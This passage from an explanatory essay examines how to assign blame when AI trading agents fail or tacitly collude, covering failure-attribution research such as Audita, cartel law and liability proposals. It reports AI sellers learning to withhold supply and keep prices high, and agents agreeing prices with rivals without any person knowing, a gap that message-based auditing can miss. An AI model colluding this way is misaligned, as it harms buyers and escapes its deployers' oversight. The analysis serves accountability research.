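Looking for one decisive error also works badly for some failures. If exactly three of the five suppliers withhold, on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, each withholding is decisive, but under the earliest-error rule Monday's supplier bears all the responsibility. If all five withhold independently, there is no decisive error, because correcting any single one would not change the outcome.

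Later studies have tried to improve both the methods and the labels. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model on failures that its researchers traced by re-running logs with changes or created by inserting faults. On the logs collected by Zhang and colleagues, the model outperformed the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18 percent. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) questions whether labels produced automatically in this way are reliable. Its benchmark collects several experts' views on each failure because more than one explanation may be reasonable.

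*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) re-runs a suspicious step several times and measures how the likelihood of failure changes, rather than asking a model for its opinion. Where steps affect one another, it uses the Shapley value. So far, its accuracy has been tested only on artificial failures with known causes.

Other recent benchmarks are still built around one answer. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) scores a method by whether it names the one responsible agent and the one decisive step, with some allowance for near misses. *BLADE* (2026) uses the same two scores on 1,228 failed runs, some natural and some caused by a fault that researchers inserted. An inserted fault is easier to score because its source is known, but a shortage that grows out of many ordinary decisions may have no such source.

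### Separating involvement from fault

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes an auditing system that can hold several agents responsible, or none. Agents sign each message and list the earlier messages they acted on. After an incident, the system discards commands that never took effect and calculates a degree of responsibility for the rest, using Chockler and Halpern's formula. It then re-runs the events to check that removing each supposed cause would have made the harm less likely. Finally, it checks whether each agent broke a duty that applied to it. An agent is culpable only if it broke a duty and its conduct helped cause the harm.

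Du and Chen tested this on a team of language models solving school mathematics problems. Three agents solved each problem, a fourth combined their answers, and others planned and checked the work. The researchers inserted faults and compared the degrees of responsibility each method assigned with the correct ones. The error was 0.589 for a language model given the whole log, 0.223 for the Shapley value, and 0.159 for a version of Audita without access to the problems' correct answers.

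The comparison favours Audita, because the researchers derived the correct degrees from the same theory of responsibility and duty that the system applies. Shapley values do not account for duties, so they were bound to differ. Even so, they were more accurate than Audita when the agents ran on the smallest of the three models tested.

In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the agent that combined the answers were jointly responsible. (Du and Chen report 95 to 98 percent, but their counts for the three sets of problems give 98, 91 and 95 percent.) The share is high largely because the experiment's rules required the combining agent to put the answers together in a prescribed way. Still, the result shows how much a search for a single culprit can miss when someone in the group has the job of catching mistakes.

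Investigators can also blame an agent when no agent was responsible. Du and Chen simulated 300 accidents for which nobody was responsible, and asked language models to name the agent at fault or answer "none". The models named an agent every time. Audita never did, but the accidents came from Du and Chen's own benchmark, which they had designed around the kinds of cause Audita can represent.

Assigning fault only to agents that broke a duty protects innocent agents from being framed. Suppose an attacker programs its agent to cause harm only if a rival's agent sends an ordinary stock report. The harm would not have happened without the report, so the rival's degree of responsibility is 1. Audita would record the rival's involvement but clear it of fault, because sending the report broke no rule.

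The same requirement leaves a gap when the rules are too weak. In the example of the five suppliers whose estimates drifted downwards, each agent followed its instruction never to promise more than its firm could deliver. If that were their only duty, an audit would clear all five and leave nobody at fault for the false figure. If they also had a duty to base each estimate on current stock, an audit of the same log would reach the opposite verdict. Du and Chen found that changing the duties while keeping the causes the same altered the findings of culpability in 69.8 percent of cases. So whoever writes the duties before an incident has a great deal of influence over who is found at fault afterwards.

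Audita also covers only influence that passes through recorded messages, so it could miss tacit collusion entirely.

### Copied agents, shared keys and split logs

An agent may no longer exist by the time somebody investigates it. Reid and colleagues point out that agents often have temporary identities and are not deterred by penalties such as dismissal. They want each agent to have an identifiable person or organisation that answers for its actions, its limits and the business process it carries out. If an organisation runs twenty copies of one design, the log may show twenty agents at fault, even though the cause is one line in their shared instructions.

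Changes to an agent also make it hard to assign responsibility. Idowu and colleagues note that developers can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost, and that there is no agreement on how much a model must change before it counts as a new one. It is also very hard to trace collusive behaviour to particular parts of a model or episodes in its training, whereas investigators of a human cartel can at least ask which employee made the decision.

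Logs often record which credential was used, such as a digital key to a service, but not which agent used it. If ten purchasing agents share a key, the supplier's log shows ten orders from one customer. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes a related problem with delegation, in which one agent passes a task and its access rights to another. Organisations seldom verify these chains of delegation or decide in advance who is accountable for each link. The remedies it describes include recording every delegation in a form that others can check and issuing access rights for one task at a time.

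Each firm in a supply chain usually keeps its own logs. A supplier may know why its agent reduced an offer, the marketplace may know when the offer arrived, and the buyer may know which goods it failed to get. Unless the three agree beforehand to keep matching records, none of them can reconstruct the whole sequence alone, and each has a reason to withhold entries that count against it. Signed records are harder to alter, but a signature made with a stolen or shared key still identifies the wrong party. After an incident involving many agents, such as the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators must first work out which agents planned it, which joined in and which only passed on messages.

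### Why cartel law looks for an agreement

A court can hold a company liable without identifying which AI agent, or which copy of it, did the harm. But to find that companies formed a cartel, it normally needs proof that they coordinated in a way the law forbids. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits a "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between firms, decisions by their associations, and concerted practices. In its 1972 *Dyestuffs* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice described a concerted practice as coordination, short of an agreement, in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation.

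US and EU law both allow firms to observe their rivals and adapt to them. A petrol station may decide not to cut its price because it expects the station across the road to match the cut. Punishing this would be awkward, since a court could hardly order a firm to ignore what it knows about its competitors. The US Supreme Court therefore held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour and a bare claim of conspiracy are not enough for a lawsuit to proceed. Under the Court of Justice's 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation.

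Under this rule, firms that cause the same harm can face different liability. In the Cournot example, two firms that each make 30 units because they fear retaliation harm buyers exactly as much as two firms that agreed to do so by telephone, but cartel law clearly covers only the second pair. This difference mattered less when tacit collusion was hard for people to sustain, but the experiments with AI sellers suggest that software may sometimes sustain it more easily.

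Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, two scholars of competition law, sorted the possibilities into four cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Collusion* (2017).

| Case | How the firms come to act alike | Position under cartel law |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | People make a deal and software carries it out | An ordinary cartel |
| Hub and spoke | Rivals use the same supplier or program | Depends on proof that the rivals agreed or knowingly took part |
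| Predictable agent | Each firm separately chooses software that reacts to rivals in a foreseeable way | Usually no agreement |
| Autonomous machine | Software learns by itself that colluding pays | No agreement, and perhaps no intent |

Courts have little difficulty assigning responsibility in the messenger case, where people agree to fix prices and software makes the agreement easier to carry out. In 2015, US prosecutors charged an online poster seller who had agreed on prices with his rivals and written code to apply them, and he agreed to plead guilty.

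Cases that involve a hub, such as those against RealPage and Agri Stats, are harder to judge. In the EU's *Eturas* case, the operator of a booking system shared by Lithuanian travel agencies sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts. The Court of Justice held in 2016 that a court could presume that an agency that knew of the message had taken part, unless the agency had distanced itself, for example by objecting to the message or reporting it. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), by contrast, a US appeals court rejected a claim about Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software. On appeal, the guests who sued had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another, and the court held that the separate licences did not in themselves restrain trade.

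Most of the experiments with AI sellers fall into the last two cases. A firm that buys a program because it matches every price cut has chosen a predictable agent. A firm that only tells a language model to maximise profit, and then finds that it keeps prices high, is closer to the autonomous machine case. The two cases differ mainly in what the firm's managers knew, so a court would look at emails, test results and instructions as well as prices.

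Agents that can write to their rivals may bring back explicit agreements, this time made without people. If one firm's agent proposes a common price and another's accepts, their messages look like those of an ordinary cartel. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under a firm's control, so a firm cannot escape liability just because software set its price. US courts ask whether the parties had a conscious commitment to a common scheme. It is unsettled whether messages between two programs can amount to such a commitment if no person at either firm knew about them.

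### New rules in California and New York

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, makes it easier to bring cases involving shared software. It amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main competition statute, and defines a common pricing algorithm as a method, including software, that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or commercial term. Commercial terms include availability and the quantity a firm produces, so the law can apply to a tool that recommends holding back supply.

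AB 325 forbids anyone to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, which was probably illegal already. It also forbids anyone who uses or distributes one to coerce another person into adopting its recommendations, and a plaintiff suing over coercion does not have to prove that competitors agreed with one another. Third, to start a lawsuit under the Cartwright Act, a plaintiff need only allege facts that make an agreement plausible, not facts that tend to rule out independent action.

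The law does little about autonomous machines. Two suppliers do not share an algorithm if each trains a separate agent on its own records. They might meet the definition of sharing one if both use the same language model and give it each other's public prices, but a plaintiff would still need to show an agreement or coercion.

New York's rule for rented housing, which took effect in December 2025, covers landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents or occupancy levels on the advice of software that coordinates among landlords. A landlord who ignores obvious signs of coordination can therefore break the law without contacting another landlord. But the rule covers only one industry, and it too applies only when a program performs a coordinating function.

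Authorities have also told companies to examine their software before anything goes wrong. In its 2024 guidance on antitrust compliance, the US Department of Justice asks whether a company has assessed the risks of the AI and pricing tools it uses. The answer can affect how prosecutors treat a company after a violation, though the guidance does not create a new offence. A record of ignored warnings would also make it harder for managers to claim they did not know the risks.

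Some rules already apply to companies that withhold supply without agreeing to do so together. Prosecutors charged Reliant over its own conduct alone, and the Italian authorities dealt with each producer in Brindisi separately. But these cases concerned electricity, where special rules limit how sellers may behave. Most component makers have no general duty to sell all they can produce.

### Who should pay

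One proposal is to make the firm that deploys the agent liable. That firm chooses the agent's goal, decides which data it sees and collects the profit. It can also compare the agent's offers with the goods in its warehouse, which an outsider cannot easily do. Idowu and colleagues warn, however, that sanctions may be unfair to firms whose agents behave in ways that nobody programmed. A small shop that rents a pricing tool may be unable to test how the tool reacts to rivals.

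The developer of the model or tool is better placed than the deployer to test it against copies of itself, and can correct a fault for every customer at once. In Lee's experiment, sellers on the same model opened at the same high price, a pattern the developer could have found before release. But the developer does not know every market where customers will use the model. The deployer controls the model's instructions and its access to rivals' prices, and small changes in either had large effects in the experiments.

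Existing product law would not fill this gap for buyers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, includes software and makes producers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It covers injury, property damage and data loss, so a buyer who only overpaid for a component could not use it to recover the difference.

Strict liability would make a firm pay for harm its agent caused even if the firm took reasonable care. It could apply to deployers, developers or both, and no one would need to prove intent. In the Cournot example, joint restriction costs buyers 1,400 a round and raises each firm's profit by 200. If each firm owed half of the buyers' loss, or 700, restriction would become unprofitable once the chance of having to pay exceeded 200/700, or about 29 percent.

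A court would still have to establish that the agents caused a loss and determine its size. Strict liability for every high price would punish honest suppliers whose plants were under repair and might discourage them from keeping a sensible reserve. If several suppliers' agents contributed, the court would need a way to divide the damages. Shapley shares would add up to the total damages, but they would not reflect which firm had been careless.

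Another approach is to regulate outcomes. An authority could limit prices during a shortage, require suppliers to offer their spare capacity, or order a firm to change an agent that keeps failing a test. It would not have to show that anyone made an agreement or intended harm. But it would still need a benchmark for competitive prices or quantities, and screening outcomes produces false alarms.

The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit certain properties of pricing programs, such as a tendency to punish a rival for cutting its price. An authority could test a program for these properties without having to find a message or an agreement. The proposal fits the evidence on programs that learn to retaliate, but it would miss Tran and Yu's simulated traders, which held back without punishing anyone. Test results for a language model also might not hold after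 its next update.

These proposals work better together because they depend on different kinds of control. A developer could answer for behaviour that appears in standard tests, and a deployer for its instructions, its choice of data and its failure to act on warning signs. Limits on outcomes would make most sense for essential goods, where a court's ruling on how to divide the blame would come too late.

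### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The party that the law requires to pay does not necessarily deserve the blame. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. The same problem can arise at a supplier. A manager sets the profit target, an engineer connects the agent to rivals' prices, a vendor provides the model, and an analyst sees stock building up but assumes somebody else is dealing with it.

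Thompson preferred to judge individuals by their own acts and omissions. He rejected blaming only the person in charge, because that person may have known little, and blaming the whole organisation, because its members did different things. He also doubted the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing anyway. When all five suppliers withhold, each could offer this excuse, and if it excused one it would excuse them all. It therefore fails morally for the same reason that the simple test for a cause fails.

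The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different worry in 2004. We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person controls it and can predict what it will do. But a machine that learns from experience may behave in ways neither could have predicted. Matthias argued that this leaves a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control to be responsible in the ordinary sense. There may then be no one to blame, whereas in the problem of many hands several people each deserve some blame and the difficulty is dividing it.

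The usual reply is that responsibility does not require anyone to predict the exact act. A haulage company cannot know which of its lorries will crash, but it knows that tired drivers cause accidents, so it is to blame for a crash caused by a driver it gave no time to rest. Similarly, a supplier may not be able to predict what its agent will offer on a given day, but it can foresee that an agent told to maximise profit, and allowed to watch a few rivals, may learn to hold back supply. Researchers have published experiments with this kind of result since at least 2020.

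If the deployer also profits from the high prices, it is unfair for it to keep the gain while buyers bear the loss and everyone involved blames the software. Profit alone does not prove fault, since a supplier may also earn more after a rival's factory burns down. But it gives the deployer a reason to ask where the extra money came from, and it weakens the objection that paying compensation would be too harsh.

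The reply is weaker for harms that benefit no one. In the downward drift, no supplier gains anything it could fairly return, though suppliers may still be careless if they never compared their estimates with their stock. A firm with many rivals also has less reason to expect collusion, which took longer to form with more sellers in Keppo and colleagues' simulations. A small buyer of ready-made software may know even less, and more of the blame then falls on a vendor that had test results and did not share them.

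A firm can foresee more once its agent is running. In January, a manager may have had no idea that the agent would keep goods in the warehouse while customers went short. By June, the firm has five months of stock and sales records. If it leaves the agent's instructions unchanged, the manager can no longer blame the agent's unpredictability, because the firm has decided to let it continue.
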